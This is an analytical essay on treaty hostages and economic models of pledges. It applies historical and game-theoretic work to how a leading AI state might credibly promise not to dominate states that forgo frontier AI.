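# Hostages as security for treaties, and what a leading AI state could pledge today

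## What a treaty hostage was, and the promise it would have to secure today

A treaty hostage was a person whom one party to an agreement handed over to the other as security for its promise. Rulers around the Mediterranean, in China and across Europe gave hostages for about two thousand years, often their own children. The hostage came home if the ruler kept his promise, but if the ruler broke it, the other side could keep the hostage or, in harsher periods, kill him. States also put up towns, jewels and money as security. A pledge is anything of value, including a hostage, that a party puts at risk to secure a promise.

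European states stopped exchanging treaty hostages after the middle of the eighteenth century, but they still make promises that the other side has reason to doubt. A state that leads in AI may soon want others to stay out of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day. In return it would offer them a share of the benefits and a promise not to dominate them. A state that accepts (a forgoing state) gives up frontier AI now and then depends on the leader's word, perhaps after the leader has become far stronger. Could the leader hand over anything that would make its word believable?

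### Given under an agreement

In his *Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defined hostages as "persons of consequence, delivered up by the promising party" and detained until that party keeps its promise. Any pledge likewise has a giver, who makes the promise and hands over the pledge, and a holder, who controls it. Forfeiture is whatever the holder does to the pledge if the giver defaults, whether killing, keeping, seizing or destroying it.

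Today the word "hostage" suggests someone seized by a kidnapper. Bennett and Weikert (2016), in *The State of Play*, quote the 1979 United Nations convention, which describes hostage-taking in terms of a threat to kill, injure or go on detaining a person. A kidnapper seizes someone and then names his demands, whereas a treaty hostage secured a promise that the giver had already made. Bennett and Weikert add that a modern hostage-taking is always a crisis, while a medieval hostageship was often a long-term social contract. Prisoners of war also differ from treaty hostages, because they are captured in fighting and don't guarantee anyone's promise. A captive held for ransom is held for money, and payment ends the matter.

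Medieval hostages were "given, not taken", a phrase that sums up Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012). The Romans made much the same distinction. Thijs (2016) treats the Latin *obses* as a technical term for a person whom one party gave voluntarily under an agreement. In *Hostages in Republican Rome*, a doctoral thesis written in 1980, Walker (2005) noted that Latin authors tended to describe people an army had simply seized as held "in the place of hostages". Greek authors used one word for both.

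A defeated city that sent its young men to Rome did so "voluntarily" in the sense that it had agreed to, but as Walker says of such contracts, a nation desperate for peace may have no meaningful choice. Bennett and Weikert warn that, in practice, one person could pass from hostage to captive to prisoner. For Vattel, the hostage became the holder's prisoner once the giver broke its promise.

### The terms of the bargain

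Most hostages went from the weaker party to the stronger. Mutual exchanges, in which each side both gave and held hostages, occurred between governments of roughly equal power and were uncommon in the ancient record. Among 101 incidents in which Walker could classify the hostages by age, 46 fell under one-sided treaties and only two under mutual exchanges. Walker found no surviving evidence that Rome ever exchanged hostages as an equal partner, and Roman law made it a capital crime to hand a citizen over to the enemy.

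How long hostages were held depended on the promise. Two English noblemen went to France in 1748 to stay until Britain restored Cape Breton. Rome's treaty of 189 BC with the Aetolian League, a federation of Greek communities, set a term of six years, which matched the instalments of the war indemnity. Other obligations have a less definite end. Rome still had Carthaginian hostages in 168 BC, thirty-three years after the peace they secured. A promise never to dominate another state has no end date, so a pledge securing it would have to stay in place indefinitely.

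Hostages held for years age and may die, which raises the question of whether they must be replaced. Rome's treaty of 188 BC with the Seleucid king Antiochus III required new hostages every three years, except for the king's son, who had to stay. The Aetolians had to replace any hostage who died. Vattel thought the giver did not have to replace a dead hostage unless the agreement required it, because the giver was not at fault for the loss. The same problem can arise with any pledge that loses value while the holder keeps it.

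A third party could also hold the hostages. In 173 BC, when debt had brought the Aetolians close to civil conflict, creditors and debtors each placed hostages at Corinth. The modern equivalent is escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions.

Medieval hostageship rested in principle on the threat to kill the hostage, though holders rarely carried it out. Later writers disagreed about what the holder could do after a breach. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius discussed the question in *On the Public Faith, by Which War is Concluded*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war. He wrote that the strict law of nations might allow a holder to kill hostages, but that no one could do so in good conscience unless the hostages had themselves committed a capital crime. By 1758 Vattel held that the giver pledged only the hostage's liberty.

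Vattel also saw a difference between people and property that matters for designing pledges. If a debtor defaults, a creditor who keeps a pledged town has at least been paid, but one who keeps a hostage gets no such compensation. A hostage therefore secures a promise only because the giver cannot bear to lose the hostage.

### Why a promise alone may fail

Suppose an army stands outside a walled town. A long siege would leave the commander with gains worth 3 and the townspeople with 1. The commander promises that his soldiers will not plunder if the townspeople open the gates and pay tribute. Under that bargain he would get 5 and they would keep 4, so both sides prefer it to the siege. Once inside, however, he could take everything, which would be worth 8 to him and leave the town with 0. The townspeople foresee this, so they keep the gates shut and the siege goes ahead.

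Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise, but one will later have reason to break it, and the other knows this. The commander may mean his promise when he makes it, and the townspeople may believe that he does, but they have to consider what he will want once the gates are open. Opening them is a power shift, a change in relative strength after the promise that gives one side more to gain or less to lose by breaking it. Here the promise itself causes the shift, because the town disarms by accepting it.

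Now suppose the commander first sends his son to live in a neighbouring city until the army has marched away. If losing his son would hurt him more than the 3 he gains from plunder, he will keep his word and the town can open its gates. (The economic models state the conditions exactly.) The son has to live outside the town, because if he were inside, the commander could take him back within an hour of entering and the pledge would secure nothing.

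The son's case also shows that the giver has to trust the holder to send him home when the army leaves. Vattel complained that holders of pledged towns found "a thousand pretences" for keeping them, and thought it very imprudent to hand over such securities. A pledge therefore helps only if the holder's promise to return it is easier to believe than the giver's original promise.

Within a country, people rely mainly on courts to enforce promises. If a builder takes a deposit and disappears, a judge can order repayment and officers can collect it. Grotius wrote that no superior power can tighten or loosen the bonds of an engagement between kings or nations, and Vattel observed that sovereigns "acknowledge no common judge". The International Court of Justice only partly fills this gap. It can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that wants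 a judgment enforced must turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two states most likely to lead in AI, both have a veto.

### The promise a leading AI state would have to make

A leading state might offer security assurances, a term from nuclear diplomacy for promises about another state's safety. The leader would give a negative assurance by promising not to attack or dominate the forgoing state, and a positive one by promising to defend that state against others. Nuclear powers have made both kinds of promise to states without nuclear weapons.

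A leader breaks a negative assurance by acting against the other state, and a positive one by failing to help when that state is attacked. Growing strength probably affects the two assurances differently. As the leader grows stronger, it could gain more by dominating a state that has disarmed, and that state could do less about it, but defending the state becomes easier. So a power shift threatens the negative assurance first, and a pledge that secured only the leader's help against third parties would not address the larger worry.

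*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the closest recent treatment of the problem, asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is concerned with preventive war, since a rival that expects to be at America's mercy later may prefer to fight now. Most forgoing states could not threaten such a war, but they could refuse the bargain, build in secret or join another power. The difficulty of making the promise credible is much the same, and the paper divides it into two parts. The first is a power shift. A deposit large enough to restrain the present government might seem trivial to a later one whose economy AI has transformed. The second is a type shift, meaning a change in what the state wants. Officials leave, their successors have other aims, and even the same people may come to want dominance once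 it is within reach. A hostage prince faced a version of both problems, since his father could grow stronger, or die and leave the throne to a brother who did not care for him.

Another complication is that, in the United States, companies build the frontier systems but the government would sign the treaty. Patell and Guest answer that the government can buy capabilities from the companies or build closer ties with them, and that foreign states may assume close links anyway. That seems right but incomplete, since a pledge that bound the government but not the companies would leave an obvious gap.

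The leading AI state would have to give the pledge even though it is the stronger party, whereas weaker parties gave most of the hostages in the ancient record. The weaker party would then need to protect the pledge from a state that might one day be able to take it back.

### How large the lead is

In late 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is second, but estimates of the gap vary by source and measure. In *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report, the researcher Samm Sacks calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. By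 October the state-run newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported at the end of November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, China's still immature chips, and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The first two causes concern compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. These reports conflict less than their headlines do, because percentages on tests and months of delay measure different things. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that America has three leading frontier developers while China has dozens of strong laboratories, a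 difference that neither measure captures. Overtaking one of those laboratories would therefore do little to decide which country leads.

A gap of this size is nowhere near a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the state holding it could impose its will on others at little risk to itself. But Patell and Guest worry that a modest head start in building capable AI could compound into a much larger one. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) for the claim that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and give its owner lasting dominance. On the other side, they cite Coates, who thinks this outcome unlikely, as well as Mitre and colleagues and Winter-Levy and Lalwani. The sceptics argue that to dominate a nuclear rival, the leader would have to push the expected harm from a counter-attack below the level it finds unacceptable,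 which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

The sceptics have a good case about China and Russia. Their argument is less reassuring for the states that would be asked to forgo frontier AI, most of which have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A leading AI state could acquire the power to coerce them long before it could safely coerce China.

Patell and Guest argue that if other states were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against them, the available measures would probably not reassure them. If they are unsure on either point, or expect the advantage to be temporary, a weaker commitment may be enough.

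### What the evidence can and cannot settle

No state has ever held a decisive advantage of this kind, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic models can show when a pledge makes keeping a promise the better choice, and what happens if the party that gave the pledge later grows stronger, but their results depend on what the modeller assumes about the parties' aims and knowledge. Individual historical cases show how rulers chose hostages and what they did when a promise was broken. But Walker points out that ancient writers often recorded the details of a hostage agreement because they were extraordinary, so the surviving accounts give a distorted picture of ordinary agreements.

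Historians' surveys of many cases correct for some of that and can show how often givers defaulted or holders took revenge. It is harder to tell from them whether hostages made treaties last longer, since rulers probably asked for hostages when trust was already low. Experiments can isolate the effect of a pledge by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, but the stakes are small and the players are not governments. Modern cases in which states pledged money, equipment or territory are closest to what a leading AI state could offer, but the givers rarely became overwhelmingly stronger while the pledge was in force.

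## Economic models of hostages: how a pledge changes the decision to break a promise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) complained that modern students of international affairs tended to equate peace with trust and good faith. He thought they might do better to take advice from criminals and ancient despots when neither existed. Old enemies had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same wine glass to rule out poison, and met in public so that neither could massacre the other. Schelling hoped that a theory of strategy would explain when such methods worked and help identify modern equivalents, even distasteful ones.

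His central idea was that people can gain by giving up some of their own freedom of choice. For example, a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Once the seller knows about the bet, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

That buyer binds himself in order to pressure the seller, but binding oneself can also make a promise believable and leave both sides better off. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, commit such an act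 in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go, because he holds the secret as a pledge of the prisoner's silence.

Schelling thought nuclear deterrence worked in a similar way. As long as each side can destroy the other's cities even after a surprise attack, each holds the other's population hostage without moving anybody. He called this "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages". Schelling added that a state which gives up its defences makes hostages of its own people. By the same logic, a state that acquired a good enough defence would free its people from being hostages, which is one way a power shift can undo a pledge.

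Hostages can also support a promise to help. Schelling suggested that the American divisions in Europe were such hostages, because their presence showed that the United States could not stay out of a war there. He thought the soldiers' wives and children might be even more persuasive. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling counted the hotline and other confidence-building measures among the descendants of these ancient practices.

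Myerson (2009) notes that Schelling taught through specific examples and did not formulate general mathematical theories. His examples show that a pledge can work, but not how large it must be or why anyone would offer one voluntarily.

### Why a buyer would offer a pledge

Oliver Williamson, an American economist who studied how firms make contracts, examined why a party would volunteer a hostage. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguished commitments, which support an exchange, from threats, which serve a rivalry, although both usually involve investments that are hard to reverse. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) described a supply contract in which the buyer gains by putting something of his own at risk.

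A manufacturer orders a component this year for delivery next year. By then he will know what the component is worth to him, which could be anything from $0 to $100 with equal likelihood, and he can still cancel. The supplier can make it on a general-purpose machine for $45, and that machine can always do other work. Alternatively, she can spend $15 on special equipment that brings the running cost down to $20 but has no other use. Competition among suppliers means that she charges just enough to break even on average. (The dollar figures are illustrative, but they satisfy Williamson's equations.)

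If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to recover the $15 she spends on special equipment. At that price, the buyer takes delivery only half the time, and she earns $30 above her running cost when he does, for an average of $15. But the buyer can get the same component from the general-purpose machine for $45, so he orders that and nobody builds the cheaper technology.

Now the buyer posts a pledge of $15, which the supplier keeps if he cancels. This lets her cut her price to $35. Canceling costs the buyer $15 and accepting costs him $35, so he accepts whenever the component is worth more than $20 to him, which happens four times in five. The supplier earns $15 above her running cost when he accepts and keeps the $15 pledge when he cancels, so she always recovers the cost of the equipment. The buyer's average gain is $17, compared with $15.13 from the general-purpose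 machine and $12.50 from the special equipment without a pledge.

The buyer posts the pledge voluntarily. He wants to offer the full amount before signing the contract because the supplier would add any shortfall to her price, though once he has signed he would prefer to have less at stake.

A forgoing state is in roughly the supplier's position, because it has to give something up first. The model suggests that a leading state that really wants the bargain should want to give a pledge too, because otherwise other states will demand more or keep their own programmes, which correspond to the model's general-purpose alternative. One weakness of the comparison is that the supplier's loss is a known $15, whereas nobody can put a figure on a state's independence.

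### How large the pledge has to be

The commander outside the walled town illustrates the condition. If he keeps his promise not to plunder, he gets 5 and his son comes home. If he breaks it, he gets 8 but may lose his son. Let *K* be what the son is worth to him and *p* the chance that he loses the son after a breach. Breaking the promise is worth 8 − *pK* on average. He keeps his word if 5 is more than 8 − *pK*, that is, if *pK* is more than 3.

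In general, if *G* is what the giver gains by breaking the promise, the giver keeps it when

*p* × *K* > *G*.

In the simplest version, from Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the giver automatically forfeits the pledge after a breach, so *p* is 1 and the pledge only has to be worth more to the giver than the gain from cheating.

In practice *p* combines the chance that the holder finds out about the breach with the chance that the holder then acts on it. Schelling pointed out, in the case of disarmament, that guaranteed punishment is no use against a breach nobody can detect, and that nobody can guarantee punishment between sovereign states. The table gives three pledges the commander might offer when plunder would gain him 3.

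| Pledge | Worth to the commander | Chance of detection | Chance of forfeiture once detected | Expected loss | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One son | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Keeps his promise |
| All his sons | 20 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2 | Breaks it |
| A chest of silver | 4 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 3.4 | Keeps his promise |

The sons together are worth five times as much to him as the silver, but pledging them doesn't secure the promise because he expects to get away with breaking it. At those odds, he would have to pledge something worth more than 30. A giver who wants to be believed may therefore do better by making breaches easier to detect than by pledging more.

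Schelling recommended penalizing visible acts even when they matter little in themselves, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. Any promise by a leading AI state "not to dominate" another would need a similar approach, because economic pressure, covert influence and cyber operations can all be hard to prove or attribute. The parties would have to name some observable acts that count as a breach, but the leader could still do harm by other means.

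### Holders who keep the pledge and holders who won't use it

Williamson doubted that money would be the ideal pledge in practice, although it looks ideal in his contract because it is worth the same to both sides. A supplier who stands to collect $15 when the buyer defaults may try to cause the default. She can withhold information the buyer needs, follow the letter of the contract while making it useless to him, or claim to have bought equipment that she never bought. Such conduct is hard to detect and to prove in court.

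Let *r* be the chance that the commander loses his son even though he keeps his promise. Breaking the promise then raises the risk to his son only from *r* to *p*, so he keeps it if (*p* − *r*) × *K* is more than 3. He must also prefer the bargain to a siege. The bargain gives him 5 and a siege gives him 3, so he will refuse to send his son if the expected loss from an unfair holder, *r* × *K*, is more than 2.

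Suppose the giver would lose his son half the time after a breach (*p*) and one time in ten after keeping his word (*r*). Any pledge worth between 7.5 and 20 to him will then work. If a less honest holder would keep the son a quarter of the time even when the giver keeps his word, the pledge must be worth more than 12 to deter a breach but less than 8 for the giver to risk it, which is impossible. With these payoffs, a bargain is possible only if *r* is less than two-fifths of *p*, whatever the size of the pledge. Offering a larger pledge cannot make up for an untrustworthy holder, because it also gives the giver more to lose unfairly.

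One response is to offer something the holder doesn't want. Williamson imagined a king who is known to cherish two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage. The king, he wrote, "is better advised to offer the ugly one", because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Williamson meant this advice for cases in which the hostage only helps the holder tell good risks from bad ones. Following it in the supply contract would backfire. If the buyer's $15 pledge were worth nothing to the supplier, she would have to charge $40 instead of $35, and the buyer's average gain would fall to $13.13, less than he gets from the general-purpose machine.

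A holder who doesn't want the pledge may also be unwilling to carry out forfeiture. Once the commander has plundered the town, killing his son won't recover anything, and it gives up the only hold anyone has over him. Schelling noted that threats in general have this problem, because the reason for carrying one out is gone once the other side has done what it was meant to prevent. One set of course notes on Williamson's 1983 paper calls this fatal to the argument, because a holder will execute or return hostages according to what suits it at the time. That seems too strong for the supply contract, where forfeiture pays the supplier and she has every reason to go through with it. But it is a serious objection to pledges of people, or of anything else that the holder can only destroy.

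A holder who values the pledge therefore has a reason to act on a breach but also a reason to invent one, while a holder who doesn't value it has little reason to do either.

Splitting the pledge into parts makes the holder less reluctant to enforce it. Schelling pointed out that nobody believes a donor who threatens to end all aid over one misuse of funds, but a small cut for each small misuse is believable, and the first few cuts make later ones more believable. Similarly, a holder with twelve hostages, or twelve instalments of money, can declare one forfeit and still have eleven as security.

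Escrow is attractive because a third party with no interest in the pledge could solve both problems, but the third party has to hold firm. In Schelling's house sale, the seller can offer the man who took the $5,000 bet a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling's remedy was to make bets with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. In a treaty between very unequal states, the stronger state could instead pressure the escrow agent to give the pledge back.

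### Binding, compensating and signalling

Raub and his colleagues studied pledges with a trust game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who can then honour the trust or abuse it. Both do better with honoured trust than with no trust, but the second player does best by abusing it. In Raub's example, an employer decides whether to pay for a new employee's training, and the employee may leave for a better offer as soon as the training ends. An employer who expects the employee to leave won't pay for it.

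As a pledge, the employee can, for example, sign a contract to repay some of the training costs if he leaves early, or buy a house near the office, so that leaving would mean selling it and moving his family again. Both pledges make leaving less attractive, and Raub calls this effect binding. Only the repayment contract compensates the employer if the employee leaves anyway.

Buying the house may also signal whether the employee expects an outside offer. Settling down weakens his bargaining position with the next employer, which is a loss only if he expects an offer. In an extended version of the model, Raub found that a pledge can signal reliability only if reliable people lose less by posting it than unreliable people do.

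Binding therefore depends on what the pledge is worth to the giver, compensation on what it is worth to the holder, and signalling on how much different kinds of giver lose by posting it. Compensation matters most when things can go wrong without any cheating, for instance if the employee falls ill. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people respond strongly to compensation.

Treaty pledges also differ in how well they bind, signal and compensate. A hostage prince could bind his father but, as Vattel saw, did nothing to repay the victim of a breach, whereas a pledged town did both. For a state that agrees to forgo frontier AI, compensation is probably the weakest of the three in the worst case, since money is a poor substitute for independence and a dominant state could take the money back. A government might signal its present aims well by posting a pledge that only a well-meaning government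 would readily risk, but the pledge would be little evidence of its successors' aims. Only binding could restrain a later government with worse intentions, provided that government still minds losing the pledge.

### Mutual pledges and trade between states

Williamson's answer to the problem of a hostage holder who is tempted to cheat was to put both sides at risk. Suppose two firms each supply the other with a component that costs $1 to make and sells for $2, and that if one cancels its purchases, the other does too. Next year the component turns out to be worth $1.80 to each buyer. A firm that only bought would refuse delivery to avoid losing 20 cents, even though the component is worth more than it costs to make. But a firm that also sells would lose $1 of profit on its own sales by refusing, so it takes delivery and comes out 80 cents ahead. If the component turns out to be worthless,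 both firms cancel, which is the right result because making it would waste money.

In this arrangement, each firm's pledge is the specialised equipment it has built to serve the other. The equipment loses much of its value if the relationship ends, but each firm keeps its own, so the other cannot steal it. Williamson thought this protection was the main advantage of the arrangement. It works only if both firms have made such investments. A firm that uses general-purpose equipment instead will sometimes want to cancel when the other needs the trade to continue.

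Williamson's evidence came from the oil industry, where rival refiners regularly swapped products. A Canadian government study had treated the swaps as a way of restricting competition. The study quoted a document in which Gulf said a newcomer had to pay an "ante", by investing in refining and distribution, before the others would deal with it. On Williamson's reasoning the ante could be a pledge, but the document is equally consistent with it being a barrier to keep competitors out.

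The same study describes how a mutual supply arrangement came under strain when one firm grew. In 1963 Imperial and Shell agreed that Imperial would supply Shell in Canada's Maritime provinces and receive product from Shell in Montreal. By 1972 Imperial thought Shell was using Imperial's supplies to grow too fast in the Maritimes, and it renewed the agreement only with a price penalty on growth above normal rates.

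Governments need such arrangements even more than firms do because, as *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) points out, they cannot rely on central enforcement. In the same year, Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied the hostage model to trade agreements between states, which they treated as self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing in this sense if the other side's only remedy for a breach is to stop performing.

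Suppose two countries cut their tariffs. Exporters in each build factories and train workers to serve the other's market, and they will lose much of that investment if the market closes again. A government that raises its tariffs invites retaliation against its own exporters, so their factories act as a pledge for its good behaviour, even though they stand on its territory. When both countries are exposed in this way, they have in effect exchanged economic hostages.

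One-sided exposure has the opposite effect. A small country that has rebuilt its industry around a large neighbour's market has given a pledge and holds none itself, so the neighbour can demand new concessions in return for keeping the market open. A state that closed its own AI programme would be in much the same position, because it would then depend on the leader's AI systems. Unless the bargain also made the leader comparably dependent on that state, the leader would lose little by cutting it off.

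*Reciprocal Trade Liberalization* offers another explanation, besides the hostage model, of why governments exchange trade concessions. It describes reciprocal agreements as a way to stop countries from using tariffs to push down the price of their imports at one another's expense. This explains why countries would want an agreement, but not why they would keep to it.

In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) still assume that governments can carry out only self-enforcing commitments, but they add that each government has private information about the political pressure it faces at home. This matters for any pledge between states, because a government's partners may be unable to tell real hardship from an excuse. Honest governments will be wary of giving pledges if their partners punish every lapse, but if partners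 accept every excuse, forfeiture becomes unlikely and the pledge stops deterring anyone.

### Repeated dealing, costs and hidden values

Many promises hold without any pledge because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to pay first. If they split the donations into many small payments and take turns, each risks only one payment at a time, and cheating early would end an arrangement that both value.

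Repeated dealing can replace a pledge or reduce the size of the one the commander needs. Suppose he and the town have a chance *w* of another bargain after each one, and a single breach would end all future bargains. Each bargain is worth 2 more to him than a siege, so future bargains are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*). That exceeds the 3 he could gain from plunder when *w* is above 0.6. If *w* is only 0.5, future bargains are worth 2, and a pledge with an expected loss of a little more than 1 will make up the difference.

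The prospect of future dealings has its own limits as security for a promise. Williamson notes that in some models of repeated trade, cooperation unravels if the parties know when the trade will end, while a pledge can secure a single transaction. Raub points out that the prospect of future dealings is also too weak to stop someone who meets a "golden opportunity", a chance to cheat that is worth more than the whole relationship. A decisive advantage might be such an opportunity, since a state that had one would have less need of anyone's future cooperation.

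Pledges are also costly even when nobody breaks a promise. The giver can't use the pledged asset, may have to pay someone to monitor the arrangement, and loses room to adapt if circumstances change. Once Raub's employee has bought his house, he is worse off if his employer breaks its promises about working conditions. In the commander's case, if he still has a one-in-ten chance of losing the pledge unfairly, a posting cost of 0.5 would reduce the largest pledge he is willing to risk from 20 to 15. The other side can pay part of the cost if it wants the bargain enough. Raub suggests that employers should reimburse more of an employee's moving expenses, provided the employee repays the money if he leaves early.

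Another complaint is that a pledge is simply something the strong extract from the weak. Critics have said this about franchise contracts, in which a restaurant chain may lease its franchisees the land under their outlets, so that they lose heavily if the chain ends the contract for poor quality. Williamson replied by supposing that the franchisees owned their territories outright. One bad outlet would still drive travellers away from the others, so the owners themselves would have reason to set up inspections and penalties. This argument is persuasive where those giving the pledge share in the gains, but less so for a defeated city that sent its sons to Rome as hostages to avoid something worse.

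The models also assume that the holder knows what the pledge is worth to the giver. Schelling thought the difficulty of knowing this was the main drawback of exchanging hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her.

Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War by imagining that every American five-year-old spent a year at kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one left. He did not see "the slightest chance" that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia, but he admitted that Americans could not be quite sure the Russians would believe it. He was less confident about sending Soviet children to the United States, because even if fear for them did restrain the Soviet government, he could see almost no way for that government to prove it.

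## Models in which the giver later becomes much stronger

If a state gives a pledge before a large advance in AI, its strength, its temptation to break its promise and the value of its pledge may all have changed by the time it has to keep that promise. The commander outside the walled town, by contrast, reached the open gates only a few days after sending his son as a hostage. In that time his army hadn't grown, plunder was worth no more to him, and he loved his son as much as before.

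### Why a growing state cannot promise restraint

James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting. But if one state expects to grow stronger, its rival may reject every division, because the rising state can demand a new one later. In the model, the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it never expects to be invaded. Both states know each other's aims, and those aims never change, so mistrust of motives plays no part.

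Powell (2006) showed how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the winner the rest. (The numbers are illustrative, since Powell works in algebra.) The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on. If the rival fights now, it can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year. From next year the rising state could expect 64 a year from a war, so it won't settle for less, and the rival can get at most 36. Even if the rising state hands over the full 100 this year, by the fourth year the rival's total income is lower than if it had fought.

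Both states would prefer a contract that gave the rival 60 every year, but the rising state would break it next year. Powell's general finding is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one period to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. In this example, the limit is a shift of 25 percentage points if both states care enough about the distant future.

A pledge can help by making a later war less attractive to the rising state. If that state would lose a pledge worth 25 a year by going to war, it could expect only 39 from fighting, and an offer of 61 to the rival becomes believable. Any pledge worth more than 20 a year would be enough, if it keeps its value as the giver grows.

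Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared its growing army, and Russian leaders might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans. Fearon thought such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He also thought that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

Finland's position in 1939 was closer to that of a state that forgoes frontier AI. The Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and war followed. A state that gives up frontier AI, like one that gives up such islands, loses some of its ability to resist later demands.

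### Two kinds of leader and four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to AI in the appendices of *Demonstrating Restraint*. In their model, a leading state is either restrained and would gain nothing by dominating its rival, or aggressive and would gain *V_D*. The leader knows which it is, but the rival knows only the probability of each.

The leader moves first and chooses a signal that lowers its own payoff by *m*. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would lower each side's payoff by *c*. If the rival holds back, the leader acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. Domination lowers the rival's payoff by *V_B*, which is greater than *c*. If the leader refrains, neither side gains or loses anything apart from the *m* the leader lost by signaling.

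There are four kinds of signal, which differ in when the leader has to bear the cost.

| Kind of cost | Example | Leader pays if the rival attacks | Leader pays if it dominates | Leader pays if it refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | 0 | *m* | 0 |
| Sunk | Money spent at the start and never recovered | *m* | *m* | *m* |
| Instalment | Upkeep of a foreign base | 0 | *m* | *m* |
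| Reducible | A deposit returned for good conduct | *m* | *m* | 0 |

A treaty hostage is also a reducible cost.

Sunk and instalment costs fail because the leader pays the same amount whether it dominates or refrains. Suppose that war would cost each side 20, domination would cost the rival 100, and an aggressive leader would gain 60 from it. (These numbers are again illustrative, and the calculations are not in the paper.) A restrained leader would spend 15 to avoid a war that costs 20, but an aggressive leader would spend it too and still gain a net 45 by dominating the rival.

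The aggressive leader gains 60 from domination and 20 from avoiding war, so only a sacrifice of more than 80 would deter it from sending the signal. But a restrained leader would rather accept a war than sacrifice more than 20, so anything large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. The other side therefore learns nothing from the signal, because the aggressive leader has more to gain from being believed.

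### How large a forfeitable pledge has to be

If the leader has a pledge at stake, an aggressive leader gets *V_D* minus the pledge by dominating and nothing by refraining. It therefore refrains only if

*V_D* ≤ *m\**,

where *m\** is the value of the pledge to the leader. A pledge of 50 would leave it with a profit of 10, so it would still dominate. At 60 it has nothing to gain, and the model assumes that it then keeps its promise. This is essentially the earlier condition for the commander, *pK* > *G*, with forfeiture certain. If the leader had a 25% chance of escaping forfeiture, the pledge would have to be worth 80.

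Both kinds of leader would post such a pledge, because the rival attacks if they don't. The rival therefore can't tell from the pledge which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to, because the pledge binds both. A pledge reveals the leader's type only if an aggressive leader would rather fight than post it. With these numbers, that requires a pledge of at least 80 and a leader who thinks leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as a war, perhaps because the rival might catch up. The aggressive leader then reveals its type by refusing, and war still follows.

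Even a government with no desire for conquest may be tempted to remove a threat that is expensive to guard against, so it is questionable to assume that a restrained leader would gain nothing from domination. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

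However, the gain from domination may be smaller than the model's language suggests. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state certain to win a confrontation could still lose a lot in it. The United States might have to divert resources from its own rapid growth, lose trade with China and risk some of its cities if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. No outsider can measure *V_D*, so the parties would have to agree on a pledge without knowing how large a temptation it had to outweigh.

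### Governments whose aims change

So far the leader has kept the same aims throughout. Now suppose that it is restrained today but has a chance *p* of becoming aggressive before it acquires its advantage. If the rival holds back, it loses *V_B* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pV_B*. If it fights, it loses *c* for certain. It therefore holds back only if *pV_B* ≤ *c*, or

*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*.

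If war means a loss of 20 and domination a loss of 100, the rival can tolerate up to a one-in-five chance that an aggressive government takes power. The risk can easily exceed that limit over time. If each presidential election had a 7% chance of bringing in such a government, and the change were permanent, the risk would be 19.6% after three elections and 25.2% after four.

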